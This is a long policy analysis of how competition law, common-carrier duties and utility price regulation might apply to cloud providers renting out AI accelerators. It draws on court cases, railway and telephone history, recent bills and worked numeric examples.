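American law addresses this through the "essential facilities" doctrine. Its best-known version comes from *MCI v. AT&T*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers' telephones, and AT&T had refused some of the connections. The court said a company in MCI's position must prove four things: that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied the competitor its use, and that the monopolist could feasibly have provided it. MCI proved all four. It met the second requirement because duplicating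 AT&T's local network would have meant laying a second telephone line to every American house, which wasn't practical.

Suppose a start-up asks AWS for 20,000 accelerators for six months to train a model that will compete with Amazon's Nova, and AWS refuses. The start-up's chances of getting a competition authority to order AWS to supply them depend on whether AWS has spare machines.

| What the start-up must prove | If AWS is sold out | If AWS has idle machines |
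|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Difficult, because AWS earns about a quarter of the world's cloud revenue and American courts rarely find a monopoly below half | More difficult, because other providers probably have idle machines too |
| It cannot reasonably duplicate the facility | Possible in the short term, since power and chips can take years to secure | Unlikely, since it can rent from somebody else |
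| AWS denied access to a competitor | Yes, if AWS says no outright, but not clearly if it offers a place in a long queue | Yes, if AWS says no outright, but not clearly if it quotes a high price |
| AWS could feasibly provide access | Only by taking machines from another customer or from Nova | Yes |

If computing power is scarce, AWS can answer that it has nothing left to sell, and if there is a surplus, it can tell the start-up to try Oracle or CoreWeave. The start-up would have its best chance if AWS alone had spare clusters of the necessary size and was keeping them from a rival, which could happen but would be hard to prove. The start-up could also try to define the market narrowly, as clusters of at least 20,000 advanced chips on one network available this year. Only a few companies sell those, but American courts have generally been unwilling to add companies' market shares together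 to establish monopoly power.

The doctrine also protects only competitors. A hospital research group that AWS turns away doesn't compete with Amazon, so it would fail the third part of the test no matter how much it needed the machines.

The US Supreme Court has since made such cases harder to win. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a competing telephone company complained that Verizon was slow to connect competitors to its network. The Court rejected the claim, saying that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it then. The justices reasoned that forcing a company to share what it has built might discourage both the company and its rivals from investing, and would leave judges to set prices and terms, which they are poorly suited to do. They left room for cases in which a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement, apparently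 to damage a rival. A developer that had used AWS for years and was cut off after launching a successful model would therefore have a better case than our start-up, which has never been a customer.

European law started with a similar rule. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted a larger publisher to deliver its copies along with its own. The Court of Justice said that a refusal was unlawful only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification and concerned an indispensable service. To prove the service indispensable, the newspaper would have to show that a second delivery network wasn't viable even for a publisher as large as the first, not merely that it was too small to afford its own. SpaceX, CoreWeave and others have built large clusters, so the start-up would probably lose on this point.

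The Court made an exception in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority had fined Google about €102 million for refusing to make Android Auto work with an app from the energy company Enel that helps drivers find charging points. The Court held that the refusal could be unlawful even if Android Auto wasn't indispensable to Enel's app, because Google had built the system for other companies' apps as well as its own. Refusing access to such a platform can be unlawful if it harms competition, unless the owner has a good reason, such as security or technical impossibility. If the work just takes time, the owner must do it within a reasonable period and may charge a fair contribution to the cost.

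Cloud companies also build their platforms for other people to use, so the start-up could argue that the exception covers AWS. It would still have to show that AWS is dominant, which is unusual for a company with less than 40 percent of a market. The analogy is also weak because a chip that AWS rents to the start-up is unavailable to other customers, whereas any number of drivers can use Enel's app once Google has connected it. A court might well accept a full data centre as an objective justification for refusing access, and would then have to decide whether AWS may count the machines it has set aside for Nova as unavailable.

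### American enforcement

American agencies have no equivalent of the gatekeeper rules, so they must prove a violation in court or negotiate a settlement. The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud business, software licensing and AI. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was sending formal demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. The FTC had not brought a case by then.

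The government's largest cases against the owners of the big clouds concern other businesses, such as Google's search engine and Amazon's online shop. In the search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025 because it might have unintended consequences. The judge later ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, which shows that an American court can require access once it has found an illegal monopoly. That order came nearly five years after the government sued. AI computing capacity grows so fast that a start-up that won access after a similar delay would enter a very different market from the one that had excluded it.

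### How far these tools reach

Competition rules can make it cheaper for customers to leave a cloud provider and riskier for the provider to misuse their data. Easier switching may also add some capacity over time, because a new provider with good prices can then win enough customers to finance its next data centre. Amazon argues that regulation will reduce investment instead. Neither effect has had time to appear, but the duties on AWS and Azure would not force them to share their machines or cut their prices, which are the obligations most likely to discourage companies from building data centres. However, the CMA found that the largest companies' investment can itself deter smaller rivals from expanding.

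These tools help much less in a shortage. A right to leave AWS is of little use to a customer if every other provider is full. The authorities also have no basis for putting a hospital ahead of an advertising company, since neither competition law nor the Digital Markets Act ranks customers by need.

Most of the tools also don't apply to providers without market power. The British commitments and the gatekeeper designations cover AWS and Microsoft, and the law on refusing to supply covers only dominant firms. Of the rules described here, only the Data Act binds a company like CoreWeave, and it deals with customers who want to leave. If CoreWeave had 1,000 free accelerators and requests for 5,000, it could rent all 1,000 to the highest bidder without breaking any of these rules.

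## Could providers be required to serve all customers on equal terms?

Several advocates of cloud regulation want to put compute providers under duties similar to those of common carriers, such as American railways in the 1920s. A railway with 1,000 free coal wagons and requests for 5,000 had to divide them fairly among the mines on its line, at prices it had already published. It couldn't hire them all out to the highest bidder, as CoreWeave could with its accelerators.

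A common carrier must serve anyone who asks for a service it offers to the public and can pay for it, as far as its capacity allows. It must charge reasonable prices and publish them. It may not give one customer better terms than another in the same position without a good reason, which is called an undue preference. Each duty would be easy to evade without the others. A carrier that had to serve everyone but could set any price could turn away an unwelcome customer by charging far more than the customer could pay, and one that charged everyone the same could still make some customers wait for months.

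### From grain elevators to telephones

Ramzanali traces rules of this kind back to at least the Roman Empire, but the American version took shape in Chicago. In the early 1870s, much of the Midwest's grain passed through 14 large Chicago warehouses. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on prices every year. An 1871 Illinois law capped their charge at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. It also required warehouses to hold a licence, publish their prices each January and accept grain from everyone without discrimination. The owners of one warehouse, Munn and Scott, ignored the law, and a court fined them $100.

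They appealed, arguing that a state couldn't set prices for a private business. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, reasoning that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Justice Stephen Field objected that all business would then be "held at the mercy of a majority of its legislature". He had a point, since the public also has an interest in bakeries, and the Court gave no clear test for telling them from grain warehouses. Since the 1930s the Court has mostly let legislatures decide which businesses to regulate this way, so the main question about the cloud is whether Congress should impose such duties, not whether it may.

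States used the same reasoning to regulate railways until 1886, when the Court ruled that they couldn't control journeys across state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The main abuse was favouritism. Railways secretly gave large companies such as Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers paid full price, as Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. Railways also charged more per mile for short local trips than for long ones, which hurt rural communities. The Act required reasonable, published rates, banned undue preference and restricted the higher charges for short trips.

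Congress took nearly 20 years and three statutes to make equal treatment enforceable. At first, a customer could complain to the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which could inspect a railway's books and order it to stop any violation. But a railway that ignored the order faced no penalty until the ICC had won in court, where judges often heard the evidence afresh. The railways won 15 of the 16 ICC cases that the Supreme Court decided by 1905. The Elkins Act of 1903 punished customers who accepted secret rebates as well as railways that paid them. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates and made its orders binding unless a court suspended them.

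Railway companies supported the Elkins Act's ban on rebates because rebates to powerful customers cost them money. If a similar law for cloud providers stopped AWS from giving Anthropic a discount, AWS might keep the difference, and a start-up would pay the same as before.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it similar powers over telephones. AT&T then controlled about four-fifths of American telephones. The ICC had been responsible for interstate calls since 1910 but had given them little attention. The Act required telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request, file their prices and charge only what they had filed. The FCC could suspend a new price while it held a hearing, and could award damages to a customer who complained. Companies also needed the FCC's approval to build a new interstate line or end service to a community, so the Act covered decisions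 about investment as well as access.

Equal terms weren't always good terms, though. AT&T's filed conditions let customers attach only equipment it had supplied to their telephones. The FCC upheld this restriction even against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, until an appeals court overruled the agency in 1956. A cloud company could likewise write conditions that treat every customer alike and still shut out a competitor's product.

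### Why railways could not carry their own coal

A railway that owns a coal mine has a reason to treat other mines badly. Suppose it charges every mine $2 a ton for freight. An independent mine loses that money, while the railway's own mine passes it to its parent company. The railway can therefore follow a rule on equal prices and still raise the charge until its competitors close. Around 1900, the Pennsylvania railways that carried anthracite, a hard coal used for heating, also controlled most of the mines.

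The Hepburn Act dealt with this by banning railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or owned, apart from timber and supplies for their own use. This is structural separation, which stops one company from owning both infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. It is simpler to supervise than a rule against favouritism. A railway with no coal of its own to carry can't favour it, so a regulator needn't search thousands of freight bills for signs of bias.

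It is simple, however, only if the law defines ownership carefully. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that the ban didn't apply to coal from a separate company in which the railway only held shares. Railways moved their mines into such companies and went on as before. The government went back to court several times, but it didn't win an order separating the Reading company's railway from its coal business until 1920.

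### Three proposals for the cloud

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that Congress or regulators should bring back these tools for AI. They favor rules set in advance because competition cases take years and correct one company at a time. Their list includes structural separation, non-discrimination, open access and price regulation, along with public alternatives and customer-owned cooperatives. They don't choose whether to adopt these measures through a new statute, agency rules or court decisions.

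They expect the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, and reply that its basic industrial structure is fairly stable. That holds up well for the industry's layers, since models still run on clouds and clouds on chips, but less well for the companies. SpaceX, now one of the largest providers, had no cloud business when they wrote. They also warn that waiting to regulate gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

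Ramzanali's September 2025 plan goes further by including the text of a bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act. It would cover every company that offers infrastructure or platform services, whatever its size, and anyone who owns or controls such a company. Ramzanali argues that a size threshold is unnecessary because small businesses play no meaningful part in the market and new entrants should meet the same standards. But the bill would place the same duties on Amazon as on specialised AI clouds, some of which are new and heavily indebted.

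Starting one year after the bill became law, a provider would not be allowed to own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software. It also couldn't share directors or staff with such a business. The ban would exempt AI that a provider uses only to improve its own operations. The ban is still very broad because it covers businesses that only use AI. Amazon's shop uses AI models, so Amazon would probably have to sell either AWS or almost everything else. SpaceX would have to choose between renting out chips and owning xAI. The ban doesn't mention chips, so AWS could keep designing its Trainium chips.

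The bill partly closes the loophole that the railways used, because it also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic is below the bill's 25 percent threshold for control, so whether Amazon could keep its shares might depend on what the company learns about Anthropic's plans.

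The bill's neutrality section bars a provider from discriminating between "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality, and counts the provider's own businesses among those users. It also bans free credits, egress fees, discounts for volume or committed spending, and the use of customers' private information to compete with them. A provider couldn't favour its partners when chips are scarce, and would have to publish its prices and policies on refusing service and setting priorities. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses.

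These rules leave providers more freedom than they seem to. The bill bans discounts for reserving capacity but not the reservations themselves, so a provider could still promise 80 percent of a new data centre to one unaffiliated AI laboratory at the list price. The bill also does not explicitly require providers to serve everyone. If a provider refused all contracts shorter than a year, it would be treating all customers alike, and a hospital that needed machines for a month would have no obvious grounds for complaint.

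The bill exempts private clouds, which are computers that a company runs only for itself. Ramzanali defends the exemption on practical grounds, because companies of all sizes still own some computers and he thinks their use of them doesn't distort the market. He accepts that Meta could therefore keep training models in its own data centres. The exemption could even reduce the capacity available to others, as Google could comply by closing its cloud to outsiders and keeping the chips for Gemini. This may be unlikely, since Google would give up a very profitable business, but the bill wouldn't prevent it.

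The third plan, in the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (May 2025), would make the dominant companies sell their cloud businesses and would put the cloud under a dedicated regulator, which Ramzanali's bill lacks. The regulator would ensure that all customers could use the cloud on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, and would run audits and stress tests. Governments would also move some of their spending away from the three largest providers. Nie and colleagues would instead start with the state commissions that already regulate electricity companies. Those commissions know how to examine a utility's prices, but a customer in Ohio may use machines in Oregon, and fifty commissions could easily disagree about which customers to serve first.

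### Dividing 100 units among 150 requests

None of the three plans explains in detail how a provider should divide its machines when it can't serve everyone. Suppose a provider has 100 units, each of ten accelerators, and four customers together ask for 150. The table shows how many units each customer would get under four rules. Prices are per accelerator per hour, and each customer pays what it offered.

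| Customer and request | Highest bidder first | Largest contract first | Equal proportional cuts | 10 units reserved for public-interest users, the rest to the highest bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory: 80 units for three years at $3 | 40 | 80 | 53.3 | 30 |
| Advertising company: 40 units for a year at $4 | 40 | 20 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Start-up: 20 units for three months at $3.50 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 20 |
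| Hospital research group: 10 units for a month at $2 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Provider's revenue per hour | $3,500 | $3,200 | $3,267 | $3,400 |

Serving the highest bidder first brings in the most money and needs no official to judge each customer's purpose, but it gives the hospital nothing. Serving the largest contract first earns less per hour, but it fills most of the machines for three years, which a lender would like. This second rule is the closest to what cloud companies seem to do now.

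Equal cuts suit some work badly. A model that needs 80 units on one network may not train at all on 53, so the provider might have to offer the laboratory all 80 units for two-thirds of the time. Customers can also cheat by asking for more than they need. If the laboratory alone raised its request to 120 units, its share would grow to 63.2, and the hospital's would fall to 5.3.

During shortages, American railways divided coal wagons among mines according to each mine's rated capacity, and critics complained that this encouraged owners to build capacity they didn't need. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered railways to include the wagons that carried the railways' own fuel when working out each mine's share, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. A similar rule for the cloud would count the chips that a provider such as Google sets aside for its own laboratory.

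Reserving ten units costs this provider only $100 an hour, about 3 percent of its revenue under the first rule. The laboratory bears most of the burden because it loses ten units. If no hospital asked for the reserved machines, the provider could rent them out as interruptible capacity until one did. But someone would have to decide who counts as a public-interest user, and a drug company that works with the hospital would apply.

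A duty to charge everyone the same price wouldn't help the hospital, which can pay only $2. If the provider published a single price of $3, the hospital would drop out before any rationing began, and the other three customers would still want 140 units.

In the 1970s the US government rationed natural gas by what customers used it for. Gas ran short partly because federal price ceilings discouraged companies from producing it for sale in other states. In 1973 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate pipelines, set out nine priority classes. Households and small businesses came first, followed by large commercial customers and factories that needed gas as a raw material or for processes that no other fuel could serve. Large industrial boilers that could burn oil came last. Pipelines were to cut off the lowest class completely before reducing supply to the one above it. In the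 harsh winter of 1976–77, most homes kept their heating while factories and schools closed. The classes did not increase the supply of gas, and companies spent years asking for exceptions and fighting over their classification in court.

For computing, this approach would rank customers by what happens if their work stops. Training can pause and resume, much as a boiler can switch to oil, so the laboratory would come last. In the example, this gives the same result as the final column. But if the laboratory used 50 of its 80 units to answer users' questions, it would claim the same class as the start-up's chatbot, and the top classes alone would need 120 units. A cloud company can't easily see what its customers' machines are doing, and often promises not to look, whereas an inspector could see whether a factory had an oil-fired boiler.

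### Putting American buyers first

Congress recently considered a much simpler priority rule for chips, based on nationality. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers through a public notice, and give them 15 business days to respond, before exporting the chips to China or another "country of concern". The exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, didn't expect the sale to cause one within a year, and wasn't giving foreign buyers better terms.

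The Senate included an earlier version in its annual defence bill in October 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it would ensure that American customers, including start-ups, "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon supported the measure. Nvidia argued that the measure would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company wouldn't deprive American customers of chips. The White House also lobbied against it, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

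Critics outside the industry had other objections. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticised the rule for applying even to older chips that "pose no threat to U.S. national security". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that the rule could shrink the world market for American chips. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) noted that the House of Representatives' version of the defence bill had no such provision. In December, negotiators left it out of the final text.

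The Commerce Department adopted a weaker form of the idea in January 2026, when it began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required exporters to certify that the sales wouldn't delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China also couldn't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. By July, Senator Jim Banks, the GAIN AI Act's main sponsor, had added a different bill to the Senate's next defence bill. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the added bill as writing the president's restrictions on the most advanced chips into law.

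The GAIN AI Act would have done little for the start-up in the table. It expressly denied officials any power to choose between competing American buyers, so Microsoft could have bought all the chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sent to China and rented them to whomever it liked. Senators of both parties accepted that the order in which a private company serves its customers could be a public concern, but only when foreign buyers were served ahead of American ones.

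### Are cloud services uniform enough?

Critics of the utility model say that cloud services, unlike electricity, aren't the same for everyone. AWS alone listed 356 products in May 2025. Nie and colleagues answer that computing power is easy to measure and that the cloud "can, or should, offer neutral, uniform service", unlike a search engine, which tailors its results to each user.

Providers of computing power could serve all customers on equal terms, but the variety of what they sell would make those terms expensive to supervise. An hour on one accelerator is easy to measure, but an hour on 10,000 accelerators joined by a fast network is a different product, and so is an hour that the provider may interrupt. Railways, which carried goods as varied as coal, cattle and furniture, sorted freight into classes and published a rate for each. Regulators then spent decades arguing about which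 goods belonged in which class.

Congress could reduce the work by applying the duty only to rented AI chips. Providers might then avoid it by offering them only bundled with software, which is one reason Ramzanali's bill also covers platform services.

### Do several competitors make the duty unnecessary?

Analysys Mason's *The European telecoms regulatory framework* argues that European telephone rules are "not a good fit for the public cloud". It says those rules reflect "a history of state-controlled monopolies", whereas cloud companies developed in competition with one another. AWS paid for the report, but the historical point is correct, at least for Europe.

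The American record is more mixed. Nine firms ran Chicago's grain warehouses when Illinois regulated them, but they had agreed on their prices, and nobody has shown that cloud companies do the same. Congress also applied common-carrier duties to road haulage in 1935, when thousands of small firms competed in it. Prices rose, mainly because permits kept new hauliers out and an exemption let existing ones set prices together, while the duty to serve did much less harm. Congress removed most of the controls in 1980.

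Publishing prices can also weaken competition. By the 1990s three large companies (AT&T, MCI and Sprint) dominated American long-distance calls, and each could read the others' filed prices before setting its own. The FCC decided in 1996 to end the filing requirement for most of these services, partly because filing made it easier for companies to match one another's prices. Three large companies also lead the cloud market. A safer rule might require providers to report their negotiated prices to a regulator in confidence, although a start-up would then have to rely on the regulator to notice discrimination.

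### Would equal terms discourage building?

Builders rely on long contracts with large customers, and a duty to keep room for everyone else would make some machines harder to fill. In the earlier $4 billion example, at 80 percent use, the capital cost was $1.14 per hour sold. If the duty cut use to 70 percent, that cost would rise 14 percent, to about $1.30. Only some projects would go ahead at that cost. During a shortage the loss would be much smaller, because the provider could sell the spare hours to other customers.

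Narechania and Sitaraman reply that regulation can increase innovation overall, because more companies will build products on a cloud that has to treat them fairly. This seems plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than data, and the gains would go to people other than the provider that pays to build the cloud.

Ramzanali's ban on all volume discounts is stricter than railway law was. The ICC let railways charge less per ton for a full wagon than for a few crates, because a full wagon cost less per ton to handle. A similar rule for the cloud would allow discounts up to the amount a long contract saves the provider. It would preserve more of the incentive to build than a full ban, but a regulator would have to examine the provider's costs.

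### What would separation lose?

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) argue that "vertical integration from chip to token is economically efficient". A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or produces. They cite savings of 20 to 25 percent on training costs, a figure that comes from Nebius, a provider that sells this kind of integrated service.

That saving comes mostly from replacing broken machines quickly and restarting the work. An independent AWS could do this too, because it would still run its own data centres, so the saving is weak evidence against separating clouds from the companies that make models. Separation would cost more where engineers design chips and models together, as they do at Google. A separate Google Cloud also couldn't use advertising profits to pay for new data centres, and would have to borrow more.

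Ramzanali thinks shareholders might gain from a break-up. Investors sometimes value a group of unrelated businesses at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers may hesitate to buy from a cloud company that competes with them. But if the gains were large and obvious, shareholders would probably have demanded a break-up already. Ramzanali doesn't say which company would keep the chips if a provider and its AI laboratory separated. In a shortage, that decision could matter more than any later rule on equal treatment.

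### Could dangerous customers demand service?

A duty to serve might force a provider to accept a customer that plans to use its machines for cyberattacks. Ramzanali's explanation of his neutrality rule limits it to "lawful and reasonable use", but the text of the bill leaves those words out. He does expect providers to have policies on refusing service, since he would require them to publish those policies. A careful drafter would add the limit to the bill. Otherwise, a court might have to supply it in a case like Parler's.

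Common carriers have never had to accept every shipment. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine exploded at an express company's office in San Francisco and killed several people. When the landlord sued over the damage to the building, the Supreme Court held in 1872 that a carrier needn't know what is in a package unless something about it looks suspicious. A carrier that had grounds for suspicion could refuse the package. In 1908 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to write rules for moving explosives by rail, and a railway could then turn away any customer whose packing or labelling broke them. The rules depended on the goods and how the customer packed them, not on the railway's opinion of the customer.

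The same approach would let a cloud company refuse anyone who hid their identity or attacked other people's computers, as long as it published the rule and applied it to everyone. It could suspend attackers immediately and let them appeal afterwards.

In the 1970s several railways refused to carry spent nuclear fuel as common carriers because they thought it too dangerous. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered them to take it, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1979. Other federal agencies had already set safety standards for the containers, and the railways couldn't impose stricter ones by refusing the traffic. The duty to serve therefore left the decision about danger to safety regulators rather than the railways.

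That arrangement needs a regulator that has already written the standards. No American agency has decided which AI training runs are too dangerous for a cloud company to host. Suppose Congress imposed a duty to serve before an agency did so, and a provider refused a customer because it feared the model might help people make biological weapons. The provider would have no official standard to cite, and under Ramzanali's bill the customer could sue it for triple damages.

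## Could a regulator set compute prices and approve investment?

A duty to serve everyone wouldn't by itself make a provider build more capacity when it ran out. American electricity companies have such a duty, but state officials also control their prices and much of what they build.

### The bargain with power companies

In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran a Chicago electricity company, told other power executives that states should regulate their industry. Cities at the time often let several companies run wires along the same streets. Insull proposed that each area have a single company and that officials set its prices based on its costs. New York and Wisconsin created strong commissions to do this in 1907, and about two-thirds of the states regulated electricity by 1920.

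The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) describes utility regulation as a social contract. The company gets an exclusive territory and a chance to earn a fair return on what it invests. In exchange, it must serve everyone in the territory, including remote farms that are unprofitable to connect, and accept public control of its prices and construction. Private companies operating on these terms deliver about 70 percent of America's electricity and 95 percent of its natural gas.

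The two halves of the bargain depend on each other. Customers who can't go elsewhere need protection from high prices, and a company that must build for anyone who moves into its area needs some assurance that it will get its money back.

Some advocates of regulating the cloud as a utility don't ask for officials to set the price of an hour on a chip or to decide whether a company may build a data centre. Nie and colleagues, for example, want state utility commissions to oversee the cloud by enforcing transparent pricing, non-discrimination and interoperability. Narechania and Sitaraman, however, do include price regulation among their tools.

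### How a regulator works out a price

A commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case, usually every few years. It first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year, using a formula that the Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017) sets out:

**Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × undepreciated capital)**

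Undepreciated capital, or the "rate base", is roughly what the company paid for its equipment, minus what customers have already paid back through depreciation. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit for shareholders. The price is the required revenue divided by expected sales.

The handout calls the return "authorized (not guaranteed)". If the company sells less than the commission expected, it earns less until the next rate case. The rate base can include only assets that are "used and useful", according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Regulated Utility Annual Revenue Requirements (RR)* (2023), so a company earns no return on a power station that produces nothing.

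American regulators can't set the return as low as they like, because the Constitution forbids the government to take property without fair compensation. The Supreme Court explained what this means for prices in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope, a West Virginia gas company, to cut its interstate charges by at least $3.6 million a year. It valued Hope's property at $33.7 million, based on original cost, and allowed a return of 6.5 percent. Hope wanted at least 8 percent on $66 million, based on the cost of rebuilding everything.

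The Court sided with the commission. It said judges should look at the result of a price order, not the method behind it. Investors should receive a return "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks", which should also be enough to keep the company's credit sound and attract new capital. Hope had little basis for claiming that the order would ruin it, since it had already earned back its owners' investment nearly seven times.

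The Court also rejected the idea that prices must give a return on the property's current market value. A gas company's market value depends on what it may charge, so basing prices on that value would be circular. The same is true of AI chips, because the value of a used cluster depends on its future rents, which the regulator would be setting.

*Hope* gives investors in a regulated compute provider less protection than they might expect, because a regulator need not guarantee a profit or use the company's preferred accounting method. But the returns must reflect the risks, and renting out AI chips is much riskier than selling natural gas was in 1940.

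### A regulated price for the $4 billion cluster

The imaginary $4 billion block of 100,000 accelerators can show how the formula works. Suppose the block costs $0.6 billion a year to run, the regulator allows a 10 percent return, and customers use 80 percent of the available hours, or about 701 million hours a year. This example leaves out taxes to keep the sums simple.

If the regulator spreads the cost of the equipment evenly over five years, depreciation is $0.8 billion a year. The return in the first year is 10 percent of $4 billion, or $0.4 billion. With running costs added, the required revenue is $1.8 billion, or about $2.57 per hour sold. If the regulator spreads the cost over 20 years, as it might for a power line, depreciation falls to $0.2 billion and the price to about $1.71. The price then declines each year as the rate base shrinks.

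| | Five-year depreciation | Twenty-year depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Required revenue, year 1 | $1.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Price per hour, year 1 | $2.57 | $1.71 |
| Price per hour, year 3 | $2.34 | $1.66 |
| Price per hour, year 5 | $2.11 | $1.60 |
| Capital not yet recovered after year 5 | None | $3 billion |

The longer schedule looks much better to customers at first. A hospital research group with a limit of $2 an hour could afford the cluster at $1.71 but not at $2.57. But if the chips are obsolete after five years, customers will have paid back only $1 billion of the $4 billion, and someone will have to cover the other $3 billion.

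The choice of schedule changes the first year's price by 86 cents an hour, while raising the allowed return by one percentage point adds about 6 cents an hour, or $40 million that year. A compute regulator would therefore have to worry most about how long chips last, and companies disagree about that. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own from five years to five and a half. Twenty years might be reasonable for the building and its power connection, so a sensible regulator would at least put the chips and the building on separate schedules.

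A second problem with the formula is that it raises prices when demand falls. In an ordinary market, a provider that lost customers would cut its price to win them back. Under the formula, if half the customers left in the third year of the five-year schedule, the rest would have to pay $4.68 an hour instead of $2.34 to bring in the same revenue. Power companies call this the "death spiral" because each increase gives more customers a reason to leave. It has rarely gone far in electricity, since few households can leave.

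### Who would pay for obsolete chips?

American utilities faced a similar question when they cancelled nuclear power stations. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. These made up 45 percent of all nuclear capacity ordered, and the utilities had spent about $10 billion on them. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* counts 117 cancelled orders by 1990.

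State commissions handled the losses in different ways. New York let companies recover everything from their customers, including a return. Oregon allowed nothing, because its voters had passed a measure that banned charges for property not in service. Most commissions allowed partial recovery. Commissions had ruled on 21 power station sites with losses above $50 million, and at least one commission allowed partial recovery for 16 of those sites. Usually the company recovered its spending over a number of years, most often ten, but earned no return during that time.

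The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, estimated that even with a ten-year period, investors bore only about 28 percent of the cost of a typical cancelled plant. Customers bore about 30 percent, and taxpayers bore 43 percent because the company could deduct the loss from its taxable income. When the period was only two years, the customers' share rose to 65 percent. The agency observed that most of the burden had fallen on people with "little or no control over the planning and construction of power plants".

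The table applies the three approaches to the $3 billion of obsolete chips, again leaving out taxes. It assumes that the provider builds a replacement cluster, sells the same number of hours and adds the old debt to its price.

| Rule | Extra charge to customers of the new cluster | Loss to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery over the remaining 15 years, with a 10 percent return | 71 cents an hour in the first year, then falling | None |
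| Recovery over ten years without a return | 43 cents an hour | About $1.2 billion in today's money |
| No recovery | None | $3 billion |

The first two rules work only if customers can't switch to another provider. A start-up wouldn't pay a surcharge of 71 cents an hour for chips that somebody else used years ago if CoreWeave offered new ones without it. To collect the money, the regulator would have to keep competitors out of the territory or charge customers a fee for leaving. European law is about to ban most fees for switching cloud providers, and a government that adopted both that ban and these rules would undermine its own policy.

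If customers can leave, the loss falls on shareholders, and on lenders if the shareholders' money runs out. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body with no shareholders, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two cancelled reactors. Specialised AI clouds have shareholders, but many also have heavy debts, so their lenders could also lose money.

The shareholders might sue, though the precedents are not encouraging. In January 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped two utilities from charging customers for cancelled nuclear plants. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Court had left it to state commissions to find a formula fair to both sides. But the amounts in that case were small compared with the utilities' total revenue. A regulator that imposed 20-year depreciation and then barred a provider from recovering three-quarters of its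 investment would expose itself to a much stronger challenge under *Hope*.

### Permission first, and judgment later

Regulators have two ways to stop a company from building too much at its customers' expense. They can require permission in advance, usually through a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", or they can review the spending afterwards and refuse to let the company charge customers for any that was unreasonable.

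The Natural Gas Act of 1938 shows how far the first power can go. It let the Federal Power Commission require a certificate for a new pipeline, order a company to extend its lines to a local distributor, and decide whether a company could abandon a service. A regulator with the same powers over computing could order a provider to build near a university, or to keep an old cluster running for customers who still relied on it.

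A certificate requirement would also make somebody responsible for judging whether the country needs another 100,000 accelerators, which no public body now has to do. The nuclear record suggests that officials may not judge this well. State authorities stopped only six of the 100 cancelled reactors by refusing certificates. The companies gave up the rest, often after spending heavily. They cited lower demand forecasts in about half of all cancellations. Many of the officials who had approved these projects had relied on the same forecasts as the companies.

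Certificates can also protect established companies. The original Natural Gas Act required a certificate to build into a market that another company already served. Under a similar rule, SpaceX might have needed permission to enter the cloud market, and AWS could have argued that customers were already well supplied. Delay would also be a problem, because at the recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing capacity would more than triple during a one-year hearing on future demand.

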